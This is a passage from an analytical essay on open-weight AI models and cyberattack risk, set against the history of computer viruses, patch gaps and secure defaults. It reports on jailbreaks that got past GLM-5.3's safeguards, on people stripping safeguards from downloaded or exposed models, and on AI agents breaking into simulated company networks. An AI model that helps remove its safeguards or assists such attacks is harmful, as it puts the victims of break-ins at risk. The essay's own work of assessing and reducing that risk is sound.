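| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 5 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 months |

These estimates agree fairly well, given how much the tests differ. They aren't convincing evidence that the lag is still shrinking, but they do suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, for which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of only four months in the first part of 2026.

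A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, because closed models are improving so quickly. In the Lyptus study, the length of task that models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models that were 5.7 months behind would handle tasks about half as long. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a test on The Last Ones in which Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. However, GLM-5.2 had reached only step 11, and Kimi K3's weights came out only about a month later.

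Defenders can use the lag to prepare. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But ordinary attackers never had access to Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 gave them capabilities they didn't already have.

### When could anyone download what GPT-6 Astra can do?

The lag allows a rough forecast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two closed OpenAI models beat the hardest range the institute had built. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with much better security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra models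 tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools during the runs, which the institute hadn't seen on its ranges before.

GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, the institute's figure, one of similar ability should arrive between January and April 2027. With Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months, it should arrive in March or April. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so by the institute's figure its open-weight equivalent should arrive between mid-March and mid-June.

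This forecast assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the lag measured on earlier models will apply to these. In July the institute warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance suggests that open-weight models are keeping up so far, but it didn't complete the institute's hardest range. The forecast also assumes that whoever builds the equivalent model will publish its weights. A developer might well decide not to, or the Chinese or American government might stop it.

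Even if the forecast is right, amateurs may not be breaking into well-run companies by spring. Nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A real company's security staff might have noticed something during the 42.6 hours that GPT-6 Astra typically needed.

The institute also switched off the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI's customers don't get that version, but anyone who downloads an equivalent open-weight model could effectively get it by removing the safeguards.

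### What a developer can do before release

Developers can't fix an open-weight model after publishing it, so they have to find its dangers first. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that anyone could do with them. It gave the larger model extra training to make it as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Even then the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. It also added little to what other open-weight models could already do, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

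This is a much better test than checking whether the model refuses harmful requests, because it assumes the safeguards are already gone. But OpenAI could only measure what its own researchers were able to make the model do in 2025. Better agent software could make the same weights more capable later, when it would be too late to withdraw them. The comparison with other open-weight models is also a weak standard when several developers use it. Each can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, but after a few releases the total increase is large.

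Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge for anyone to extract. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on hazardous biology before training several small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after a good deal of later training on that material, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use the information if someone supplied it with the question.

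*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot similarly removed material related to cyberattacks from training, so that the open release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models could do. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 per cent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

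The filtering therefore removed 9.5 points out of a gain of about 57, or roughly a sixth. The released model fails twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one, which could matter to an amateur who can't help the model when it gets stuck. But it is still far better at hacking than the model it replaced, and AISI's December results are for this filtered version. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7 per cent by Moonshot's count, so an attacker could regain about half of the ability the filtering removed by downloading that model instead.

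Filtering training data probably works less well for hacking than for biology, because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. A developer can remove papers on a dangerous biological virus without making its model worse at anything most customers want, but removing the ability to find bugs in code would take away one of the main things it is selling.

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but some do little of this. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. None of those techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested.

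A closed developer can also keep improving its safeguards for all users at once, whereas a downloaded model has at best the safeguards it had when it was released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the time when people try to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still works, and attackers can try again, but the company can watch them do so, and it applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky.

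The argument over publishing attack tools has therefore started again, this time about open-weight models. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same systems can stop millions of other attacks. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Uren thinks trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals is hopeless, and would rather governments focus on improving security.

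Delangue has a point about companies like his, which have the staff to start using a new model in an emergency. But most of the victims in this history were people who had never changed the password on a camera. Uren is probably right that access will spread whatever governments do, though even a six-month delay would help if defenders use it.

### What it costs to run one

Someone who had made one virus with VCL could make a hundred more for free, but every attempt with an AI model uses computing power.

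Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, nearly 50 times as much as the best gaming graphics card of 2025 had. Most amateurs would therefore have to rent hardware to run the model.

Running these attacks is not very expensive, though. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. The typical successful run against Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A bored teenager might hesitate to spend $168 on an attack that may not work, and would certainly hesitate to spend $16,800 trying it on a hundred companies, but a criminal who expects a ransom wouldn't. Running costs should therefore discourage bored teenagers, the most common kind of early virus writer, more than professionals.

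An attacker can also use a model on someone else's computer. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a survey of open-weight models that people were running with Ollama, a popular free program, on machines anyone could reach over the internet. They watched thousands of these models over 293 days, according to Carrier Management. Criminals could easily take over such machines and have them write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense.

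In hundreds of cases, somebody had explicitly removed the model's safeguards. The researchers could read the standing instructions that owners had given to about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harmful activity. That is a small share, and "could enable" is a loose standard. The survey also missed every model on a properly protected machine, presumably including those run by more careful criminals. It is better evidence that free computing power is available than of how much crime people commit with it. Many of the models were versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which are much easier to run than Kimi K3 and much less capable.

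Smaller models are improving too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. Epoch measured general ability, and hacking ability may take longer to catch up, as it seems to with larger open-weight models. If the same timing holds for hacking, by about September 2027 someone with a good gaming PC could run a model at home that matches GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, and each attempt would cost little more than the electricity.

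## Why more malware did not mean proportionally more damage

Most new viruses never caused any trouble. In October 1993, 71 of the roughly 3,200 viruses known to researchers were in the wild, or 2.2 per cent. By May 1999, according to Gordon, about 150 of about 30,000 known viruses were in the wild, or 0.5 per cent. The number of known viruses had grown more than ninefold, while the number in the wild had about doubled.

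These counts are a poor measure of damage. Gordon's second count came two months after Melissa had reached 100,000 machines, yet Melissa is only one of the 150 in that count. The total was also easy to inflate, because anyone with a construction kit could add hundreds of viruses to researchers' collections without infecting a stranger's computer.

### Six years of records at IBM

*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) used a better measure. For six years, the researchers and their colleagues at IBM collected records from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies and disproportionately in American ones. Whenever a virus got into a company, someone recorded the date, the location, the name of the virus, and the number of PCs and disks infected. The researchers reasoned that if a company's habits stay the same, viruses will get in more often when more computers outside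 the company are infected.

Fewer than 10 per cent of known viruses ever appeared in these records. In the year to mid-1995, ten viruses caused more than two thirds of the incidents. About a hundred others caused the rest, and most appeared only once. A well-prepared company had about one incident per quarter for every 1,000 PCs. That rate had barely changed for several years, although virus writers were by then producing three or four new viruses a day.

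IBM's share is higher than Gordon's because the two measured different things. Gordon's figures cover viruses that people anywhere in the world reported as spreading at a particular time. IBM counted every virus that appeared in its sample at least once in six years. That sample would have missed a virus that spread only among students or home users, and IBM's incident rate describes companies that managed their computers unusually well.

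### The epidemic threshold

White and colleagues explained the pattern with a model from the study of infectious disease. Each computer is either infected or not. An infected computer passes the virus to others at a rate β, and people find and clean infected computers at a rate δ. If *i* is the share of computers that are infected, then

change in *i* per unit of time = β*i*(1 − *i*) − δ*i*

The factor (1 − *i*) is there because a virus gains nothing by reaching a computer it has already infected. When very few computers are infected, this factor is close to 1, so the virus spreads only if β is greater than δ. The infected share then rises until new infections balance removals, which happens at

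*i* = 1 − δ/β

Suppose β is five times δ. Early in the outbreak, each infected computer infects five others on average before somebody cleans it. The infected share eventually settles at 1 − 1/5, or 80 per cent.

Now suppose that β is 10 per cent below δ. Each infected computer infects 0.9 others on average, and each of those infects another 0.9. The total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to ten computers before the virus dies out. White and colleagues simulated both cases on a network of 100 machines and saw only very small outbreaks in the second.

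A slightly better virus can do far more harm. If β is 10 per cent above δ, the infected share settles at about 9 per cent. Among a million computers, about 90,000 would be infected at any one time, whereas the virus just below the threshold would infect ten in total. Even the better virus would usually die out, because the first few infected computers may be cleaned before they infect any others. In this model, the chance that a virus released on one computer takes hold is also 1 − δ/β, so about ten out of eleven such releases would fail.

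This helps explain why thousands of viruses did so little damage. Kephart and White (1993) concluded in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* that many known viruses were below the threshold. Viruses made with the VCL kit were probably below it too, because they often broke the programs they infected, which led people to remove them. A thousand viruses that each infect ten computers do less harm than one virus that infects 90,000.

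But the simple formula overstates how common successful viruses became. Even the most widespread infected only a small percentage of computers. To settle at 1 per cent, a virus would need a β only about 1 per cent above δ, and it's unlikely that many different viruses were all so close to the threshold. A better explanation is that people mostly swapped disks within small groups. A virus soon had few new computers left to infect in one group, and it reached another only when somebody carried a disk there. White and colleagues found that local sharing could slow a virus so much that it took months or years to become common.

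### Why Brain and Stoned became rare

Some common viruses later almost disappeared, and antivirus software does not seem to explain why. Even old antivirus programs could detect all the common viruses, so if the software had been responsible, all of them should have declined, but only some did. White and colleagues, who worked for a company that sold antivirus software, admitted that they would have liked to give it the credit.

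They found a better explanation in how computers had changed. Brain, the virus from Lahore, infected floppy disks but not hard disks. It spread well when people started their PCs from a floppy disk and then used other disks in the same session. Once most PCs had hard disks, people rarely did that, and after 1990 Brain appeared in IBM's sample only once.

Stoned, once the most common virus in the world, copied itself only to disks in a PC's first floppy drive. It had started out on 5.25-inch disks, and manufacturers were switching that drive to the 3.5-inch size, so the virus had fewer and fewer machines to infect.

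Microsoft Windows had a larger effect. File viruses infected programs, while boot viruses hid in the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. When IBM's researchers tested typical file viruses, they found that Windows often wouldn't start on an infected PC. The owner had to repair the machine or reinstall everything, which removed the virus even if the owner never knew about it. Most boot viruses let Windows run normally, so people had no reason to look for them. File viruses fell from about half of incidents to about a tenth by mid-1995. The researchers had predicted in 1994 that this decline would continue.

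In the model's terms, hard disks and smaller floppy disks had lowered β for particular viruses, and Windows had raised δ for file viruses, though nobody had intended these changes as a defence.

Antivirus software can't explain why some viruses declined while others spread, but it may have kept all of them less common than they would otherwise have been. White and colleagues also found that within a company, good antivirus software and central reporting made outbreaks much smaller.

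This kind of accidental protection will probably work less well against AI agents. The Stoned virus couldn't adapt to a new disk drive, but an agent that encounters an unfamiliar system can try another approach. Removing an entire type of weakness, for example by selling cameras without a default password, would still protect people from agents as well as worms.

### Michelangelo

In early 1992, newspapers and television warned that the Michelangelo virus would cause a computer disaster, but none occurred. The virus, which had first appeared in New Zealand a year earlier, was designed to overwrite part of the hard disk if someone started an infected PC on 6 March, Michelangelo's birthday.

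*Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) traces the forecasts day by day. In January, news agencies reported that the manufacturer Leading Edge had shipped up to 500 computers infected with the Michelangelo virus. The next day, one agency wrote that the virus could erase data from hundreds of thousands of machines. On 11 February, Reuters reported that John McAfee, who ran an antivirus company, estimated that 5 million PCs were infected. By 3 March, a computer scientist in Hamburg was saying that a quarter of American PCs were infected, which would have been about 15 million.

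According to Smith's article *The Little Virus That Didn't*, in the American Journalism Review, McAfee had based his figure on a study that found the virus on 15 per cent of computers at 600 sites. He told Smith that he had given reporters a range of 50,000 to 5 million, and that they had used the highest number. Many reports didn't mention that he and other forecasters sold antivirus software. McAfee denied hyping the threat and said the coverage had cost him money.

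By the end of 6 March, only about 2,000 reports of damage had come in worldwide, according to an expert quoted in USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992). The telephone company AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. Roanoke Times' *Virus Doesn't Live Up to Its Billing* (1992) reported that 300 South African pharmacists lost their data, in one of the more serious cases. McAfee now estimated that the virus had hit 10,000 computers, assuming that 5 per cent of victims had called him.

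The warnings may have saved several thousand people from losing their data, but they can't explain the difference between a few thousand victims and 5 million. Some people argued that the warnings had prevented the disaster, and many users had taken precautions. Shops sold out of antivirus software, and Symantec gave away more than 250,000 copies of a program that removed the virus. But when people checked their computers, they found Stoned about three times as often as Michelangelo. White and colleagues had estimated that Michelangelo would destroy the data on about as many hard disks as would fail by chance that day. The National Computer Security Association, an American industry group, thought it would damage at most 20,000 computers if nobody took precautions.

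The forecasters were right about what Michelangelo could do to a PC but overestimated how many PCs had it. Anyone predicting damage from AI models has a similar problem, because tests measure what a model can do to a simulated network, but forecasters still have to guess how many people will use it against real ones.

### Melissa and ILOVEYOU

White and colleagues warned in 1995 that their reassuring findings might not last. They expected the internet to make the problem substantially worse over time, because viruses written for worldwide networks could spread very quickly. The few such viruses that had already appeared had died out within hours or days, but White and colleagues didn't expect that always to happen.

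Email greatly raised the infection rate, β. Melissa mailed itself to as many as 50 addresses from each victim's computer, so the outbreak could grow if just over one copy in 50 infected a new computer. A copy could also reach another continent as quickly as the next desk. As Serazzi and Zanero point out in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, the internet undermined the assumption that people share software with only a few others nearby.

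Some email addresses also reach many more people than others. If one of Melissa's 50 addresses was a mailing list, everyone on the list got a copy. In the older model, a virus dies out if β/δ is below 1 divided by the average number of connections per computer, where β is the rate of infection along each connection and δ is the rate at which infected computers are cured. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, proves that the correct threshold is 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table of which computers are connected. This eigenvalue tends to be large when a few computers have very many connections, which lowers the threshold.

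For example, suppose a hub is connected to 100 computers that have no other connections. The average number of connections is about two, so under the older rule a virus would die out if β were less than about half of δ. But λ for this network is the square root of 100, or 10, so the threshold is a tenth of δ. A virus that under the older rule looks much too weak to spread can persist by repeatedly infecting the hub.

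Melissa's first confirmed victims reported it on Friday 26 March 1999. By Monday it had reached more than 300 organisations, and one site received 32,000 infected messages in 45 minutes, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1999). The volume of messages forced companies to shut down their email, but Melissa apparently did no permanent damage.

ILOVEYOU, also known as Love Letter, was worse. It mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address books, arrived during the working week, and overwrote picture, video and music files. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock 2000), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, states that the first reports came from Asia on 4 May. By 6 p.m. Eastern time that day, the CERT Coordination Center had received more than 400 reports, covering over 420,000 internet-connected computers. The hospitals and clinics of the Veterans Health Administration received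 7 million copies, compared with 750,000 of Melissa. At the Department of Health and Human Services, some email systems were down for up to six days.

Copycats made the ILOVEYOU outbreak harder to stop. Defence officials counted at least 14 versions, with subject lines such as "Joke" and "Mother's Day", which got past filters organisations had set up to block the original. One version, which posed as a virus warning, could also overwrite files a computer needed to run. Changing a subject line takes almost no skill, so people who could never have written ILOVEYOU may well have prolonged the disruption.

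Both outbreaks began with individuals who had no criminal organisation behind them, and their success depended heavily on Microsoft's software. Only 7 of the 20 federal agencies that Brock's office contacted escaped widespread infection by ILOVEYOU, largely because they used other email programs. The software people used had mattered a great deal with Stoned too, but this time it mostly helped the attacker.

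### What did the outbreaks cost?

Nobody knows what ILOVEYOU cost. Brock reported early estimates from $100 million to more than $10 billion and said his office had no basis for judging the total. Nextgov's *Love bloomed amid bureacracy* (2000) reported 47 million infected computers and at least $6 billion in damage. That is over 100 times as many computers as the CERT Coordination Center had heard about on the first day. The centre must have missed many, but a gap that large is a reason to distrust the higher figure too.

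Records of the clean-up are more reliable. The Department of Labor spent about 2,800 hours recovering from ILOVEYOU, which comes to $140,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. The Veterans Health Administration received 7 million messages but spent only about 240 hours. These figures leave out the work people couldn't do while their email was down, which was probably the larger loss and is much harder to estimate.

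Later estimates of the damage were not much more reliable. *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a report for the US Congress, found that consulting firms' estimates of worldwide losses in 2003 ranged from $13 billion for viruses and worms alone to $226 billion for all overt attacks. The report called the firms' methods "basically anecdotal." Companies also had good reason not to disclose their losses, since share prices typically fell by 1 to 5 per cent in the days after news of an attack.

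In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) collected 93 public damage estimates for 24 incidents since 1998 that each caused at least $800 million of damage in 2025 dollars. For ten of the incidents, he found only one figure or several identical ones, and many figures came from popular articles listing the worst viruses in history. He rejected the FBI's estimate of $80 million for Melissa as an outlier. He may be right, but that figure would have kept Melissa off his list, and an estimate from investigators isn't obviously less reliable than one from a magazine.

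### Heavy tails

The damage figures are rough, but a few outbreaks clearly did much more damage than thousands of other viruses put together. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are rare but large enough to account for much of the total. The typical case is therefore a poor guide to the average.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 viruses, 990 do no damage, nine cost $10,000 each, and one costs $10 million. The average is about $10,000 per virus, and the worst virus accounts for 99 per cent of the total. Someone who studied 100 of them at random would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the worst one, and would probably conclude that the average virus costs $100 or less.

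IBM's six years of records could have misled people in much the same way, because they described ordinary viruses accurately but included nothing like Melissa. Evidence that most amateurs fail when they try to misuse AI models has the same weakness, because the total damage may depend mainly on the few who succeed.

Even with a heavy tail, ten times as many viruses would cause ten times as much damage on average only if the new ones were as likely as the old ones to be disastrous. Most new viruses in the 1990s weren't. Many were minor variations on old ones or came from kits, and they were too badly made to spread. Whether AI models increase the damage therefore depends on whether they help people make more viruses that could cause a major outbreak, or only more that fail to spread.

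### When an agent attacks targets one by one

A virus writer had to write a virus only once, and it then used each infected computer to spread to more. Someone who uses an AI agent the way the man in Addis Ababa did has to direct it at each company separately, and each attack uses computing power. The epidemic model doesn't apply to these attacks, because hacking one company doesn't automatically lead to hacking others. It would still apply to a worm written with an AI model's help.

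This makes a sudden worldwide outbreak less likely, but it also removes the protection that the threshold gave. A virus just below the threshold infected about ten computers and died out, so a mediocre virus was nearly harmless. An agent that succeeds against only one company in 100 will still break into about ten of every 1,000 it attacks, and its user can then attack another 1,000. As before, the expected harm is attempts × success rate × average loss per success.

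The main effect of open-weight models is probably to increase the number of attempted attacks. People who couldn't have attacked anyone before can now try, and one person can run several agents at once without a developer closing the account. The main limit on attempts is money. A full attack on one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. If one in 50 such attacks succeeded against real companies, each success would cost about $2,300, and a $50,000 ransom would cover that more than 20 times over.

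The success rate depends on the targets as well as the model, and the number of easy targets is limited. Suppose an agent succeeds 10 per cent of the time against 1,000 badly protected companies and 1 per cent of the time against 9,000 better protected ones. If attackers try each company once, starting with the badly protected ones, the first 1,000 attempts produce 100 break-ins, but the next 9,000 produce only 90. Ten times as many attempts would then produce less than twice as many break-ins. Attackers may also interfere with each other, as the operators of rival Mirai botnets did when they competed for the same cameras.

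If a better model raises the success rate at the well-protected companies from 1 to 5 per cent, the same 9,000 attempts produce 450 break-ins instead of 90. Defenders can also use models to find and fix weaknesses, so the rate could fall instead. Open-weight models are therefore more dangerous if they make harder targets vulnerable than if they only lead more people to attack easy ones.

The loss from each successful attack depends partly on what the attacker does after getting in. Stolen data is worth little to a thief who can't find a buyer, and a ransom is no use to one who can't collect it without getting caught. A model can give advice about both problems, but it can't supply a trustworthy buyer. These obstacles mostly deter people who want money, because they will stop attacking if it doesn't pay. They do less to protect victims from someone who just wants to delete their files.

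Attackers' limited attention also used to limit the damage. One person can't read the files of 600 companies, work out which are valuable and negotiate with every victim. AI agents can do much of this, and in the JadePuffer attack they also negotiated the ransom. If agents become reliable at this work, attackers will be able to do more harm with each break-in and attempt more break-ins.

Losses can still be heavy-tailed when agents attack one company at a time. Most break-ins cost the victim a modest amount, but a few hit a hospital or a supplier that thousands of other companies depend on. The attacker may not know how important the target is. The people who took down Dyn, and with it much of the web, were trying to knock PlayStation players offline. If one company in 1,000 is this important, an amateur who breaks into 14 companies at random has about a 1.4 per cent chance of hitting an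 important one. A thousand such amateurs would together hit about 14 important companies.

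## The race between patches and attacks

Attackers rarely have to discover a new flaw to break into computers, because software makers keep publishing patches, or fixes, for flaws that other people have found. Attackers compare the old version of a program with the patched one to see what changed, then work out how to break into computers that still run the old version. Some users install a patch within hours, others take months, and some never do. Security researchers call the time between a patch's publication and its installation the patch gap. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched yet.

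### Blaster and Sasser

On 16 July 2003 Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that handles requests from other computers. At least three groups put exploit code online within a week, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003). On 11 August, 26 days after the patch, somebody released Blaster, a worm that broke into unpatched Windows computers without their owners doing anything. Its author was probably not an expert, having copied the attack code from a published exploit and made a basic mistake with random numbers.

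According to Communications of the ACM, at least 1.4 million users hadn't installed the patch. CRN's *Happy Anniversary MSBlast* reports that Microsoft counted nearly 10 million victims. Researchers who watched a large block of unused internet addresses for the worm's attacks never saw more than about 106,000 infected machines in a day, but they saw nothing from most networks.

Sasser followed the next spring. Microsoft published the patch on 13 April 2004, and the worm appeared 17 days later, on 30 April. eWeek reported that at least three demonstrations of how to exploit the flaw had circulated on security mailing lists in the meantime. Network Computing's *Fast-Spreading Worm Has Infected As Many As 1 Million PCs* gives an early estimate of 500,000 to 1 million infections. Tech Monitor reported that Sasser made computers restart repeatedly, which kept many victims from staying online long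 enough to download the patch.

HITBSecNews' *Sasser is fastest written Windows worm* (2004) treats the shrinking delay between patch and attack as a trend, but a contributor to the security mailing list Bugtraq pointed out that worms for other software had appeared sooner. The Witty worm came one day after the flaw it used was announced, though it infected only about 12,000 machines. Later attacks could be much slower. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ransomware worm WannaCry arrived 59 days after the patch. But in 2026 attackers exploited flaws in two programming tools, Langflow and Marimo, within a day of their disclosure, according to Digital Today.

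| Attack | Year | Time from patch or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Scalper | 2002 | 10 days |
| Blaster | 2003 | 26 days |
| Witty | 2004 | 1 day |
| Sasser | 2004 | 17 days |
| WannaCry | 2017 | 59 days |
| Attack on Langflow users | 2026 | 20 hours |
| Attack on Marimo users | 2026 | 9 hours 41 minutes |

Someone wrote the Witty worm in a day without AI, so speed alone doesn't prove that AI built the exploits in the two recent cases. But only unusually good programmers used to be able to work that fast, and most attackers weren't that skilled.

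### Why people patch late

Blaster's victims had almost four weeks' notice, and security experts had told them to expect a worm. Morrison's *Blaster Revisited* uses a story based on real cases to show how a company could still be unprepared. An electricity company had more than 100 terminals in shops where customers could pay their bills in cash. The terminals connected by slow dial-up lines, and the patching software kept hanging. Staff had skipped one server because they planned to retire it that week. On some laptops, the logs showed that the patch had run, but security restrictions had stopped it from replacing the files.

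A contractor then brought an infected laptop into the building, and the worm reached about 500 of the company's own machines. Some terminals were down for three days, and the company lost more than $1 million in revenue. Nobody involved was especially careless. Companies also delay patches on purpose, because a patch can crash other software and installing it often means downtime.

When attacks arrive faster, the biggest change is for reasonably careful organisations, which used to patch quickly enough and no longer do. The Blaster worm appeared 26 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited. At that speed, a company that patches after 14 days is safe, and one that takes 60 days is exposed for 34. If the attack takes one day instead, the first company is exposed for 13 days and the second for 59. People who update within hours are about as safe as before, and people who never update are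 exposed either way.

### What scanners miss

Antivirus companies are in a similar race. Their scanners recognize known malware by its signature, which may be a search string, as in the early 1990s, or a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Until someone obtains a sample, writes the signature and delivers it to customers, scanners miss new malware unless it resembles something older. Hashes are especially fragile because changing one byte of the file changes the hash.

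Scanners still seem to have helped a lot. eWeek's *Microsoft Says Worm Infections Declining, but Web Attacks Rising* reports that computers without protection were 5.5 times as likely to be infected. The owners' habits probably explain part of that difference, since people who skip antivirus software may also skip updates.

Signatures work best when many attackers use the same code, which is why scanners caught kit viruses so easily. A model can write a new program for each attack. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, published in July 2026, examines one such program from a break-in on 3 June. The attacker logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials and within minutes ran this program, a script that listed the company's users, computers and groups. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in a legitimate program for copying files to cloud storage.

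The script's title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED," which suggests that the attacker had pasted error messages into a chatbot until the errors stopped. The script tried five different ways to find the company's main directory server, where a human programmer would have picked one or two. One still contained a placeholder server name that the model had made up. The script also produced a neatly formatted report on the data it had collected, and Huntress doubts that anyone asked for this report.

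The script was new, so no scanner could have had a signature for it. But however a model writes such a script, the script has to request the same lists from the company's servers, and Windows can log those requests. Huntress used these logs to reconstruct the whole script. Later in the break-in, the attacker also used an off-the-shelf tool, which a signature scanner could have detected.

Huntress sells this kind of monitoring, but its argument is sound. Administrators also list users and copy files, so someone has to decide whether an alarm is serious. Unlike a large company, a dentist's office usually has no one to do that overnight.

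It isn't clear how common these scripts are. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed a year of the company's cases, up to June 2026, that staff had tagged as involving AI. Of the 34 that the review confirmed, nearly all involved attackers disguising ordinary malware as AI software. The review would have missed scripts whose writers had removed the obvious signs of a chatbot, so the true number is probably higher. Still, fake downloads, an old trick, seem to have been the more common problem that year.

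### Changing the default

Patches and signatures have to reach users in time. Changing software's default settings can protect users from attacks that nobody has written yet.

Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but Microsoft shipped it switched off. A firewall blocks connections that a computer didn't ask for, so having it on would have stopped Blaster from reaching most home PCs. Three days after Blaster appeared, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Bekker, 2003) reported that the company would switch the firewall on in new copies of Windows XP. Steven Lipner, Microsoft's director of security strategy, said the original choice to leave it off had probably been right at the time. Existing users got the change in August 2004, in a large free update called Service Pack 2, so most of them didn't benefit from the firewall until about three years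 after it first shipped.

Service Pack 2 could also interfere with existing programs, and CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a US government notice, told users to back up their data before installing it. Companies usually put off safer defaults because everyone who relies on the old setting notices the change, while the people it protects never find out that it helped them.

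Seltzer (2004), in *Don’t Toss That Personal Firewall*, thought that a better firewall, switched on from the start, would have prevented much of the damage from Blaster and Sasser. Some evidence supports him. CRN's *Symantec* reports that the antivirus company saw an average of 30,000 hijacked computers a day searching for others to infect in the first half of 2004, and 5,000 a day in the second half. Most of the drop came in mid-August, as Microsoft was distributing Service Pack 2. It came even though attackers were producing more malware, with the number of new Windows viruses and worms rising by 64 per cent over the same period, to 7,360.

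The firewall may not explain the whole drop. The drop was very sudden for an update that many people hadn't received yet, and the service pack also included a large collection of earlier patches. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, had just estimated that botnets might control as many as a million machines. Worms also came back. By 2009 they were the second most common threat Microsoft (2009) saw, and a firewall doesn't help much against worms that arrive on USB sticks.

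Microsoft took much longer to block Office macros. Macro viruses had been spreading in Word documents since 1995, and Melissa made them notorious in 1999. For years, Office warned users about macros but let users enable them with a click, so attackers wrote documents that told people to click. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the one-click option. It began the change in April, 23 years after Melissa, paused it in July after customers complained, and resumed it later that month.

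Proofpoint, an email security company, reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. Much of this happened before Microsoft's new default of blocking macros had reached most users, so some criminals were probably switching in advance. Email attacks continued, because professionals needed only a few months to move to other kinds of file, such as disk images and shortcuts. An amateur with an old macro kit would have had to wait for somebody to write a new one, whereas an amateur with an AI model could ask it for another method the same day.

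Even so, secure defaults should hold up better than signatures against AI-written malware. IBM's researchers had seen Windows accidentally wipe out file viruses, no matter how many new ones people wrote. A thousand different AI-written worms would all fail against a firewall that blocked their connections, unless one exploited a flaw in the firewall itself.

### Six versions of Firefox

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether an open-weight model could exploit the patch gap by itself. The test used GLM-5.3, which a US government testing centre had called the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. The target was Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users.

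Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see the change when its developer, Mozilla, fixes a flaw. Mozilla gives fixes uninformative descriptions and, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late. But a fix appears in the code before the new version ships, and until then even people who update promptly can't install it.

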